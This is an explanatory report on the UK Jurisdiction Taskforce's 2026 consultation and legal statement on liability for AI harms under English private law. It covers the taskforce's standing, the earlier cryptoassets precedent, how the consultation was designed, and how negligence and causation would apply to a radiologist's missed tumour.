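# The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's consultation on liability for AI harms

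## What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is and what force its legal statements have

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is a group of judges, lawyers and others that explains how English law applies to new technology. From 14 January to 13 February 2026 it held a public consultation on a draft document about who has to pay, under English private law, when artificial intelligence causes harm. Its chair had announced the project in March 2025, and the group published the final text on 7 July 2026. The UKJT calls such a text a legal statement. Its weight depends on who wrote it and on what judges later do with it, because it is neither an Act of Parliament nor a court decision.

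### The taskforce and its purpose

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls presided over the civil division of the Court of Appeal, chaired the UKJT throughout the project. The other members listed on its website include two other senior judges, Richard Snowden and Antony Zacaroli; the barristers David Quest and Lawrence Akka; a Law Commissioner, Sarah Green; and people from the City of London Corporation, the law firm Linklaters and the software company DocuSign. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, sends an observer.

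The taskforce sits under LawtechUK, a programme that supports legal technology businesses. The Ministry of Justice provided an initial £2 million for the programme in 2019 and has continued to fund it by grant, though LawtechUK (2025) describes the taskforce as an independent initiative. Vos (2025), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*, dates the taskforce to 2018. The taskforce's own website gives 2020, which must be too late, since its first legal statement came out in November 2019.

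The UKJT exists to promote English law as well as explain it. Henderson Chambers' *Lucy McCormick invited to join the UKJT sub-committee on AI* (2025), a notice from the chambers of one of the AI statement's drafters, gives the objective as market confidence and "a degree of legal certainty", so that people choose English law for dealings in new technology. Companies that trade across borders can usually choose which country's law governs their contracts, and have reason to avoid one whose answers they cannot predict. The UK earns money when they choose English law, and Vos put the contribution of legal services to the UK economy at £37 billion a year.

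### Why the common law leaves questions open

Private law covers claims that people and companies bring against one another, not prosecutions by the state or challenges to what public bodies do. Some claims rest on a contract, in which the parties have agreed who bears which risk. Without a contract, the claimant usually has to rely on a tort, a civil wrong that the law compensates. Negligence is the most important tort for AI. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. For example, a driver owes other road users a duty of care and breaches it by reading a phone at the wheel. If that inattention causes a cyclist to break a leg, the driver is liable for the injury.

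Most of the rules of negligence are common law, meaning that judges made them case by case rather than Parliament setting them out in an Act. Under this system, a court has to follow the reasoning on which a higher court based an earlier decision.

Courts rule only on disputes that people bring to them, so a new legal question stays open until somebody suffers a loss, finds a defendant worth suing and takes the claim to judgment. If the parties settle before trial, the court never rules on the question. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* notes that courts have examined liability for AI harms in few cases. The UKJT acknowledged in its draft, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026), that English private law had "never previously needed to address the capability of autonomy" except in humans.

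Even when a legal question is open, lawyers can predict, with varying confidence, how judges will decide it, because judges extend old rules to new facts by analogy. The final AI statement relies on this in a passage quoted in Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*, which cites the ability of negligence law to "adapt, incrementally, to novel factual situations". Mishcon de Reya's lawyers thought the draft statement thoughtful but still expected uncertainty to last until a body of case law exists.

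### What kind of document a legal statement is

A legal statement is a forecast of that sort, written and published by a panel of specialists. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* describes its role as explaining how the common law "is likely to deal with" the problems that new technology raises. The UKJT defines it more ambitiously, as an authoritative statement that "aims to provide the best possible answers" to critical questions of English law. In *The Launch of the Legal Statement on the Status of Cryptoassets*, Vos (2019) said that the drafters of the first statement had written down "what they believe English law actually to be", rather than what they would like it to be.

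The UKJT's legal statements bind nobody. A statute can change the law, and courts must apply it whether or not they find it persuasive. A judgment settles a dispute between particular parties, and if the court is senior enough, its reasoning binds other courts in later cases. Reports of the Law Commission, the independent public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, are closer to the UKJT's statements because they aren't binding either, but the Commission can recommend that Parliament change the law. Whittaker, who served on the AI statement's expert group, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement contains no proposals for reform.

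That boundary is less strict in practice. In March 2025 Vos said the UKJT would write the AI statement "with an eye to" whether legislation was needed, and a conclusion that existing law is adequate is in effect an argument against legislating.

The UKJT's website promises at least one legal statement a year. The AI statement was the fourth in not quite seven years.

### The cryptoassets statement of 2019

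The first statement, on cryptoassets and smart contracts, has the longest record in court. It dealt with how cryptoassets fit into English property law, which divides personal property (roughly, property other than land) into things in possession, which someone can physically hold, and things in action, which are rights that a court will enforce, such as a debt. In *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885), Lord Justice Fry said that there was no third kind. A bitcoin fits neither description because nobody can hold it and it gives its owner no right to sue anyone. If that meant it was not property at all, there would be consequences for the law of theft, fraud, inheritance and insolvency.

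The UKJT began with a short list of questions and consulted widely on whether they were the right ones. Four barristers, Akka, Quest, Matthew Lavy and Sam Goodman, then wrote the answers and took in comments from 29 experts. (For AI, the UKJT also put the draft answers out for public comment.) The barristers concluded that cryptoassets have all the marks of property, and that neither their novel features, such as intangibility and a shared ledger, nor their failure to fit the two old categories disqualified them. But because nobody can physically possess a cryptoasset, the rules on bailment, which govern goods left in another's keeping, do not apply. The barristers also concluded that smart contracts, which are agreements that computer code carries out at least partly by itself, can satisfy the ordinary requirements for a contract.

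A judge used the reasoning on property 25 days after the launch. Hackers had encrypted a Canadian company's computer systems, and its English insurer paid the US$950,000 ransom by sending them 109.25 bitcoins. Investigators traced 96 of these to an address at Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. The insurer asked the High Court for a proprietary injunction, an order that protects a particular asset while the claimant tries to establish a right to it. The court could grant one only if the bitcoins were property. According to the case summary, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), Mr Justice Bryan found that bitcoins met the four criteria in a 1965 House of Lords decision: they are definable, third parties can identify them, third parties can take them over, and they have some permanence. On the harder question of whether English law allows a third category of property,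 he adopted the UKJT's reasoning.

The judge said that the legal statement was not a statement of law, but that it was relevant because of its "detailed and careful consideration" of the question (Bartlam, Widdup and colleagues, *Case summary*, 2020). Two earlier English cases had treated cryptocurrency as property, but Collyer Bristow's *Court confirms status of cryptoassets as 'property'* (2020) points out that neither had gone into the issue in depth. The UKJT's barristers supplied the argument those cases largely lacked, and it persuaded the judge much as a good textbook might have.

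The ruling had limits. Quest and Jones, one of whom helped write the statement, say in *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts receives first judicial approval* that it has "no formal status as a legal precedent". They add that the judge was hearing an application for a temporary order without notice to the other side, so the insurer had to show only that there was a serious issue to be tried. No defendant was there to argue that bitcoins are not property. Quest and Jones also thought the judge's grounds for jurisdiction over the foreign defendants were problematic, and the statement did not cover what remedy the insurer might finally obtain. A firmer decision came in 2024 in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*. According to SCL's *High Court considers cryptocurrency status in English law* (2024), the High Court confirmed for the first time after a full trial that a cryptocurrency, in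 this case Tether, can be property.

Legislation took longer. The government asked the Law Commission to review digital assets in March 2020. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Law Commission publishes final report on digital assets* (2023), the Commission issued a call for evidence in 2021, a consultation paper in 2022 and a final report on 27 June 2023. The Commission thought the common law could already treat digital assets as property, in a third category of their own, but, as Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View* reports, it recommended a statute to clarify the point. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* became law on 2 December 2025. Under its operative section, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. This removes the old objection but does not declare any particular cryptoasset to be property. Six years earlier,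 the four barristers had said that the common law already did much the same.

The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* describes the Act as a close match to the Commission's own recommendations. The Commission also ran its own consultation, although its chair had observed the UKJT's work in 2019. Crediting the Act to the UKJT would therefore go too far. Vos (2025), in *The International Jurisdiction Taskforce*, makes the smaller claim that the statement gave the market certainty while the Commission prepared its report. That seems about right, because an Act would have had little left to clarify if the statement had settled the matter completely.

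The UKJT published two more statements before the one on AI. The first, in February 2023, addressed whether companies can validly issue and transfer shares, bonds and other securities on a blockchain. The second, in April 2024, addressed how insolvency law applies to digital assets. Whittaker writes that courts and practitioners have widely cited both the 2019 and 2023 statements, but does not name any cases.

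### How much authority the AI statement has

The UKJT calls the AI statement "authoritative" too. It was already using the word on its page inviting comments on the draft, *Liability for AI Harms under the private law of England and Wales*, so the word can only refer to the standing of the people who prepared the text. The final version does not bind the courts. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its disclaimers that it "is not intended to be legal advice" and that nobody should rely on anything in it "as being relevant to any particular circumstances".

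Judges may well follow the statement even though it does not bind them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce names six barristers as drafters, including Lavy, who chaired the drafting, and eight other experts whom they consulted, including Quest and Akka. All three had worked on the 2019 statement. The judge who hears the first serious negligence claim over an AI system will have little English authority to rely on, as Mr Justice Bryan had little on bitcoin, and one side will surely cite the statement. Vos's chairmanship of the taskforce probably helps, though it is hard to say how much. He was not deciding a case, so a judge who disagreed with the statement would not be departing from one of his rulings. Laura Gallagher of Pinsent Masons expects the statement to be "highly influential", as do Mills & Reeve's lawyers, but these are informed guesses from firms that advise on the subject.

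A statement can also influence decisions made outside court. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that international investors rely on the earlier statements when they choose English law for technology deals. Someone drafting a contract for an AI product, or deciding whether to settle a claim, needs a working assumption about the law now, and the statement provides one.

Still, no court has to accept a legal statement. It is written without parties, proven facts or opposing counsel to challenge its reasoning. Public consultation only partly makes up for that, because respondents can object but the drafters decide which objections to accept.

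The record of the cryptoassets statement may also lead readers to expect too much of the AI statement. Whether a bitcoin is property is close to a yes-or-no question, and the answer carries over from one case to the next. Liability for AI harm depends far more on the details of each case. Pinsent Masons quotes the UKJT as saying that "much will turn on the capabilities and limitations of the AI in question", on how autonomous it is and on how closely people supervised it or should have. A judge could therefore accept every general proposition in the statement and still have most of the case to decide.

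According to its website, the UKJT aims to demonstrate through its legal statements that English law can respond flexibly to new technology. That aim gives it an interest in finding that English law can handle new technology. In November 2025, before the draft was published, Vos said that the statement "may conclude" that the law is well equipped for AI harms. This is a reason to read the reasoning closely rather than to dismiss it. In a May 2019 lecture, Vos was prepared for an unwelcome answer on cryptoassets, saying that if they turned out not to be property, Parliament should consider a quick and simple fix.

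No known judgment has cited the AI statement since July 2026. Stevens & Bolton's commentary of 1 September mentions none, although a passing reference in a minor case would be easy to miss. It is too early to conclude much from this, because a negligence claim over an AI system can take years to reach judgment, and many will settle first. The cryptoassets statement reached court in under four weeks because the insurer needed an urgent order before the bitcoins were moved again.

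## How the AI liability project was launched and the consultation run

### The launch

Work on the AI statement began in December 2024, when, according to Whittaker, the UKJT set up a subcommittee to ask "whether and how English law provides adequate redress" for harm from AI.

Vos was already talking about the project in public on 5 February 2025, five weeks before the fuller announcement in March. Vos (2025), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls at the LawtechUK Generative AI*, was mainly trying to persuade lawyers to use AI. Liability came up as one reason why they could not ignore it, because he expected claims over the careless use of AI, and over careless failure to use it, to become one of the biggest fields of legal work. He gave three examples of what the legal statement would answer:

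- When, and on what legal basis, does the common law make someone pay for physical or economic loss that the use of AI causes?
- How does vicarious liability apply? This is one person's liability for a wrong that someone else commits, typically an employer's for an employee's.
- When is a professional liable for using AI, or for not using it?

On 12 March Vos gave the reasons for the project and said it would concentrate on harm to third parties. These are people, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot, who have no contract that settles who bears the loss.

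Vos thought "perhaps the strongest" reason for the AI project was uncertainty in the market about when the developers and users of AI tools would be liable, but he offered little evidence for this. In November 2025 he was a little more specific, saying that worry about liability was "thought to be" putting some professional firms off AI tools. When the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (2019) consulted on cryptoassets, it could point to firms that had told the Financial Conduct Authority they needed a clearer legal position before using the technology at scale. Neither of Vos's 2025 speeches on the reasons for the AI project cited comparable evidence.

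The uncertainty is still real, but some of it may be among non-lawyers about points that lawyers regard as settled. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, conceded that common lawyers might find it obvious that the ordinary law of negligence applies to AI, but said that many other people were unsure how it would apply. A legal statement can help with such doubt even if specialists learn little from it.

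Vos also pointed to calls in the UK for new regulation of AI and new liabilities for its use. The government would need a reliable account of existing law to assess those calls. This point seems right, since nobody can tell whether a new liability would fill a gap without knowing what existing law covers.

His remaining reason was that the European Union and the United States had started similar projects, and he wanted "to make sure that English law is not left behind". The American project belongs to the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of US common law. *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the Institute's Council approved the work in October 2024 and put Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, in charge. The American project is narrower than the UKJT's because it covers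 only bodily injury and property damage.

The Institute was also more cautious about what it could write. It often produces Restatements, which set out the law as the courts have developed it, but for AI it chose to write Principles, which often recommend best practice and mainly address legislatures, agencies and private bodies. Geistfeld explained that there was not yet enough case law that "could be usefully restated". English courts had also decided few AI cases, so much of the UKJT's statement would have to rest on analogy.

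### The European directive and its presumption of causality

Vos had in mind the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. It addressed the difficulty of proving what caused an AI system's harmful output. For example, a company might train a system for ranking emergency patients on data that fall below the legal quality standard, and the system might put a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue. To win a negligence claim against the company, he would ordinarily have to prove that the poor data caused the wrong ranking. That could mean explaining the inner workings of a system that even its developer may not fully understand.

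Article 4 of the European Commission's proposal would have required courts to presume the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output if three conditions were met. The claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It had to be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output. The claimant also had to prove that the output had caused the damage. In the example, the patient would have to prove that the data was defective and that waiting had caused harm, but not that the defective data had affected the ranking.

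The reasonable-likelihood condition excluded breaches unrelated to the accident. If a company failed to keep a system within its permitted area of operation and the damage happened outside that area, the condition would probably be met. Failing to file a document with a regulator would not be enough. The defendant could also rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. For AI systems the EU classed as high-risk, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the court thought such proof excessively difficult.

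Vos told his March audience that the directive would "in effect" reverse the burden of proof. That was too strong, because the claimant would still have had to prove fault and damage. He also said that one of the conditions was proof that "the breach caused some damage". That cannot be right, because a claimant who could prove it would not need the presumption. The Commission's text instead requires the claimant to connect the damage to the AI's output.

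By then the directive was also unlikely to become law. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) describes how abruptly its prospects changed. On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of the proposal, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, and a six-week stakeholder consultation opened on 3 February. On 11 February the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". A month later Vos still described the EU as working on the directive.

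He was partly right. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Commission did not formally withdraw the proposal until October 2025, and one of the Parliament's committees was still giving its opinion in May, calling the directive premature and unnecessary. But there was no longer much risk that English law would fall behind because of this directive.

In November Vos acknowledged the withdrawal and changed his argument. He said the directive had implied that existing law might be inadequate, encouraging the perception that English law had a gap too. That is a weaker reason for the project than a rival regime about to take effect. By August 2026 he was using the comparison with the EU to recommend English law. The EU was relying instead on its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, and he expected its complexities to cause difficulty and even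 confusion. Commercial parties, he said, would choose systems of law that were clear. The project could continue without its European motive because the market uncertainty he had described did not depend on what the EU did.

### What the project covered

In March 2025 the project aimed to explain the existing law and to consider whether Parliament needed to change it. Vos repeated both aims in November, saying that the overarching question would be whether English law was equipped to provide redress for AI harms, and whether and where legislation might be needed.

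About ten weeks later, the consultation instead asked "in what circumstances, and on what legal bases" the common law would make someone liable for loss resulting from the use of AI, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). This is almost exactly the first of Vos's questions from February 2025. The new wording assumes that the law will impose liability in some circumstances, whereas the November version allowed for the answer that English law was inadequate.

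The consultation proposed no reform. Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* explains that this is because the UKJT is not the Law Commission, and Wiggin's *AI and Legal Liability* reports that the UKJT does not see it as its role to propose "policy-based reforms". The drafters may have had little choice, since barristers have no mandate to recommend legislation on the taskforce's behalf. But a respondent's call for a reform such as an English version of the presumption of causality would have been outside the consultation's scope.

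Alongside its main analysis of negligence, the draft took up four narrower questions:

- Does vicarious liability apply to loss that AI causes?
- When is a professional liable for using AI or failing to use it, and who pays if the AI's output is wrong?
- Can anyone be liable without being at fault?
- Does liability follow from a chatbot's false statements?

The first two come from the February speech. The other two added defamation law and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless.

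The draft focused on people who had not meant to cause harm. According to SCL, the UKJT reasoned that English law can generally deal with deliberate wrongdoers, and that their use of AI as a tool is unlikely to change the analysis. On this view, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write deceptive emails is in the same legal position as one who writes them without AI.

Contracts received much less attention than negligence. Businesses in the AI supply chain, from suppliers of training data to developers of models and applications to users, mostly deal with one another under contracts that set out who bears which loss. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that liability in such cases depends so heavily on each contract's wording that few general principles can be drawn.

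The UKJT excluded several fields. Bristows lists criminal law, public law, intellectual property, competition, tax and regulation, and data protection was also outside the scope. Whittaker adds that the final statement also excludes economic torts (wrongs such as inducing someone to break a contract) and the question of how AI systems form contracts. The statement covers only England and Wales.

These exclusions removed much of what people were suing over, so the UKJT was writing mostly about claims that English courts had yet to see. When the American Law Institute launched its project, Geistfeld said that the first US cases about generative AI largely concerned copyright and privacy. Such subjects can reasonably be left to others because they have their own detailed rules, and the Institute also left them to separate projects.

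### Who wrote the draft

Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) names the six barristers who drafted the statement as Turner, Matthew Lavy, Iain Munro, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick and Isabel Barter. Lavy and Munro both practise at 4 Pump Court. Munden's chambers, 5RB, is best known for media law, which is useful for the statement's part on defamation.

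The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) lists eight people in the "wider expert group" consulted on the project. It lists three of them as professors: Ryan Abbott, Peter Wills and Sarah Green. Akka and Quest came from the 2019 drafting team, and Whittaker heads the AI advisory practice at the law firm Burges Salmon. Michael Workman is a former Law Commission lawyer, according to Inner Temple Library's *AI and its impact on private law, liability, causation, proximity* (2026). The UKJT does not give an affiliation for Matt Frank.

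The group was well qualified to predict what judges will do. Barristers argue for claimants in one case and defendants in the next, so there is no obvious reason to suspect them of favouring either. But with the possible exception of Frank, nobody on the list was there to represent the companies that build AI systems, the insurers that cover them or the people the systems injure. Those groups would have to give their views through the public consultation.

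### The consultation of January and February 2026

The UKJT annexed the full draft to its consultation paper and asked consultees three questions, which Bird & Bird and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) both reproduce. The first was whether the draft covered appropriate and useful subjects in an appropriate and useful way and, if not, which other issues "within scope of the project" it should address. The second was whether the draft's approach to defining AI was appropriate and, if not, what consultees would replace it with. The third was whether they had any other comments on the draft's approach or conclusions.

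So consultees could say that the draft had the law wrong only in response to a general invitation at the end. The UKJT did not ask whether consultees had suffered harm from AI, turned down an AI tool for fear of liability or had trouble insuring one. Their answers would have tested the claim about market uncertainty on which Vos had based the project.

It is not entirely clear whom the UKJT hoped to hear from. On its own page, it invited "industry experts" to respond. Henderson Chambers' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), from McCormick's chambers, described it as a public consultation and extended the invitation to "lawyers and stakeholders". Nothing suggests that the UKJT would have turned anyone away, but a patients' group reading the taskforce's page might not have realised it could respond.

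People could respond by email to a Ministry of Justice address or attend an online event on 27 January. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026), a blog post for technology start-ups by someone who attended, describes some of the discussion. The writer asked what the draft meant by "users", a word that software developers tend to reserve for individuals, and learned that it included businesses. Someone else asked whether the courts could treat AI itself as a product, so that strict liability would apply. The panel replied that extending strict liability to intangible products would be such a large change that the decision was ultimately for Parliament, acting on the Law Commission's recommendations.

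The consultation closed on 13 February. Legal IT Insider gives the opening date as 14 January and Henderson Chambers as 15 January, so it ran for 31 or 30 days, counting the first and last days. Many people had less time in practice, because SCL and Henderson Chambers did not publish their notices until 22 January, and anyone who waited for the online event had 17 days left. The consultation paper was about 90 pages long.

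### How the design compares with 2019

The UKJT had taken the reverse approach in its cryptoassets consultation, seeking views on the legal questions rather than on draft answers. Regulation Tomorrow's *UKJT consultation on issues underlying cryptoassets, DLT and smart contracts* (2019) dates the opening to 9 May 2019, and the deadline was 21 June, just over six weeks later. The 33-page paper listed the questions that the UKJT proposed to address, explained the technology, and asked only whether those were the principal issues and what was missing. The UKJT wrote that the statement had to deal with the issues "that market participants themselves are most concerned with".

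| | Cryptoassets, 2019 | AI harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the UKJT published | A list of questions and an explanation of the technology | A full draft statement |
| What it asked | Whether these were the right questions | Whether the draft was appropriate in its subjects and definition, plus any other comments |
| Length of the paper | 33 pages | About 90 pages |
| Time to respond | 9 May to 21 June | 14 or 15 January to 13 February |
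| Event | Public meeting in London, 4 June | Online, 27 January |

Publishing a full draft lets people say exactly what they think is wrong with it. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents the claimant side, objected to particular numbered paragraphs and even to a single example about a radiologist. Respondents could not do this in 2019. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019), a few offered views on the answers, but only the specialists whom the UKJT approached saw a draft before publication.

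The disadvantage of consulting on a draft was that the drafters had already settled the scope, structure and provisional answers by January 2026, and respondents could suggest new issues only within that scope. Drafters are also less likely to start again after writing 90 pages than after writing a list of questions.

Letting the public comment on the questions made little difference in 2019, so not doing so may not have mattered much in 2026. The UKJT received more than 140 written responses in 2019, from academics, technologists, businesses and private individuals as well as lawyers. A very large majority approved of the proposed questions, and the drafters left them largely unchanged. But those questions were easier to get right, because the UKJT deliberately avoided issues where the possible facts varied too much for a general answer to help. Negligence involving AI is full of such issues,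 so the drafters' choice of which situations to discuss mattered more, and the people who knew most about those situations were mostly outside the drafting group.

The short window is harder to defend. Respondents had almost three times as many pages to read as in 2019, and about 30 per cent less time. That favours organisations with staff whose job is to answer consultations. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers has a legal policy manager, and Bird & Bird was already planning a response when it published its note. A small software company or a charity for injured patients would have had to notice the consultation, understand 90 pages of legal analysis and agree on a position in about a month. The start-up blogger was an outsider who managed to take part, but one with the confidence to read a legal document of that length.

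The UKJT could have held both kinds of consultation. Thirteen months passed between the creation of the subcommittee and the publication of the draft, enough time to ask the public in 2025 which questions mattered, but it seems not to have done so. Even without that earlier round, a longer consultation window would have had little downside, since the final statement did not appear until nearly five months after the deadline.

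## What the draft statement said about who is liable

The January 2026 draft covered each stage of a claim over AI harm, from finding someone to sue to proving causation. It gave confident answers on some points, but on others it only described what a court might do.

### What the drafters meant by AI

The draft statement defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to Robolawyer, technology here means something that does not occur naturally, and it is autonomous if it generates outputs that nobody programmed in advance. The draft statement gave autonomy three features: the output is hard to predict from the input, the reasoning between them is opaque, and the user has only limited control over the result. A chatbot that words its answer differently each time counts as AI, but tax software that applies fixed rules to a user's figures does not, however complicated the rules are.

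No definition of AI is generally accepted, and one based on a particular technique could soon be out of date. The drafters wanted to identify what makes AI difficult for the law. As Mishcon de Reya explains, English law has traditionally made people liable for their own voluntary acts or for those of a human agent. When a system produces an output that nobody chose, it is less obvious whose act caused the harm. The government's 2023 white paper on AI had used two characteristics to define AI, adaptivity and autonomy. Bristows reports that the drafters considered including "adaptability" as well, but decided that any legal problem it raised would already arise from autonomy.

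The exact boundary of the definition matters little in the draft, because the draft imposed no duties on anyone and a court would apply the same law of negligence to the tax software as to the chatbot. Under a statute such as the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the definition determines who has to comply.

### Why a person or company has to be liable

The draft statement started from the premise, which it treated as settled, that AI has no legal personality. A company does have legal personality, so people can sue it as well as its directors. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so either some person or company is liable or the victim bears the loss. HSF Kramer points out that a Law Commission discussion paper had raised the possibility of granting personality to some AI systems, and that the draft did not mention it.

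The possible defendants make up what the draft statement called the AI supply chain. Data providers supply the material for training. Foundation model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose models. Application developers build products for particular uses on top of those models, and the users of those products include businesses. One company can fill more than one role. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs ChatGPT.

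Contract is the "primary – and often sole – basis for allocating liability" between these parties, according to the consultation paper as quoted by SCL. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* quotes the draft's list of the terms that usually matter, which are "warranties, indemnities, limitations and exclusions". If an application developer warrants to a hospital that its software will find 95 per cent of tumours above a certain size, and the software finds fewer, the developer has broken the contract, however carefully it worked. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for a loss, while limitations and exclusions cap or remove liability.

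The draft statement said that cases needing a separate analysis in negligence might be rare. That is plausible for disputes between businesses, but an NHS patient has no contract with anyone in the supply chain. Contracts can also leave a business in the middle of the chain exposed. Bishop, Richards-Gaskin and colleagues (2026) observe that AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens when customers use their products, so an application developer may owe its own customers more than it can recover from its model supplier.

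### Negligence and the missed tumour

Suppose a radiologist at an NHS hospital checks a scan with a tumour-detection application built on a foundation model. The application flags nothing, the radiologist reports the scan as clear, and the cancer spreads before anyone finds it. The draft statement uses a radiologist to illustrate several of its points, and its general propositions cover most of the rest of this example.

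The patient has suffered physical harm, even though the software only produced information. This helps the patient's claim, because a negligence claim for purely financial loss requires a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other.

**The radiologist** owes the patient a duty of care, whether or not they use software. The draft statement said that in many cases courts would treat AI as a tool of whoever controls it. To show breach, the patient must prove that the radiologist fell below the standard of reasonably competent radiologists of the same rank and specialism, perhaps by accepting the software's answer without looking at the scan. The patient must also prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a careful reading would have found the tumour and that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

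The draft statement said that in many cases the peculiarities of AI have no bearing on causation. For example, the patient does not have to explain why the software missed the tumour.

The draft statement also said that a radiologist could be negligent for *not* using AI if the available system was extremely effective at finding tumours and a reasonable radiologist would have used it. The patient would then have to prove that the system would have found their tumour, possibly by having an expert run it on the original scan.

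The draft stated firmly that the hospital, as the employer, is vicariously liable if the radiologist was careless at work, and that it is not vicariously liable for the software, because software without legal personality cannot commit a wrong. The patient could still argue that the hospital itself was careless in choosing the application or in deciding to use AI for this task.

Replacing an employee with AI can therefore leave a victim worse off. If a warehouse worker carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor, the employer has to pay even if it hired and trained the driver well. If an AI system was driving, the visitor has to find somebody who was careless in building, choosing or supervising it, or bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. Mishcon de Reya saw a potential gap in the law here. The draft did not discuss non-delegable duties, which can make a hospital liable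 for a supplier's defective tool. Mills & Reeve notes that the final version added a discussion of them.

**The application developer.** The developer's liability is less certain. The draft statement said the developer might owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. This seems a sensible way to divide responsibility, because it leaves radiologists mainly responsible for mistakes that any competent radiologist should notice and makes the developer more likely to be responsible for those a careful radiologist would miss.

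A developer that issues updates to deal with risks may be more likely to owe a duty, since it has acted as though those risks were its responsibility. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a commentary on the final version, calls this somewhat surprising because it could discourage developers from fixing faults. But it finds support for the view in *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively maintained cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners who said thieves had taken their coins. It also expects the discouragement to be weak, because a developer that leaves a known fault alone makes a loss more likely and may be in breach if a court finds a duty anyway.

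To prove breach, the patient would need expert evidence about the training data, the testing and the guardrails. The software learned its rules for recognising a tumour in training instead of having them written by a programmer, so there may be no faulty line of code to point to. AI can also reach its objective in unexpected ways. The software might have learned to recognise the type of scanner that cancer wards use, and so miss tumours on scans from other machines. If a reasonable programmer could not have predicted how the software failed, the claim may not succeed.

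Causation is also harder to prove than in the claim against the radiologist. The patient has to show that more careful development would have led the software to flag the tumour, that the radiologist would have acted on the warning, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

According to Bristows, the draft statement said that a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from an unforeseeable use of its model that someone further down the supply chain had not tested sufficiently. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that its developer should have foreseen a particular one. The application developer knows what its product is for and can test the model for that purpose.

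The foundation model developer could still be liable. If it had advertised its model to hospitals for reading scans, the patient could argue that this use was foreseeable. The draft left open how far up the supply chain a duty of care can extend, calling the question highly fact-sensitive. Even if the developer owed a duty, the patient would still have to show that a careless fault in the underlying model caused the miss, rather than something the application developer added.

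The patient could lose against all of them. If the radiologist acted reasonably and neither developer could have predicted the failure, nobody was negligent. The same happens when a human doctor makes an error that reasonable care would not have prevented, but this result could become more common if AI systems often fail in ways that nobody expects.

### Proving causation when the AI is opaque

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. The draft statement accepted that opaque AI can make this hard to answer, but described the difficulties as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those English courts meet in other cases. It treated evidence that someone failed to keep separately from facts that nobody could establish.

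The draft statement relied on *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) to address missing evidence. In that case, a claim for hearing loss, the employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, the court should judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. By analogy, if the application developer should have logged the inputs to its software and did not, a judge might presume facts against the developer.

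This would give claimants only part of what the European Commission's abandoned presumption of causality offered. *Keefe* helps when the defendant failed to keep a record it should have kept, but it does little for a patient suing a defendant who kept complete logs that no expert can interpret.

Experts may be able to fill some gaps by experiment. A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, an option that claimants rarely have after an ordinary accident. These simulations depend on somebody having kept the version of the system that made the mistake.

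For cases where scientific knowledge is too limited to prove causation, the draft statement pointed to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after more than one employer negligently exposed them to asbestos. Science could not identify which exposure was responsible, so the "but for" test would have defeated claims against every employer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. The draft statement suggested that courts might develop a similar exception for AI, perhaps beyond personal injury, although A&O Shearman notes that the courts have not yet taken *Fairchild* that far.

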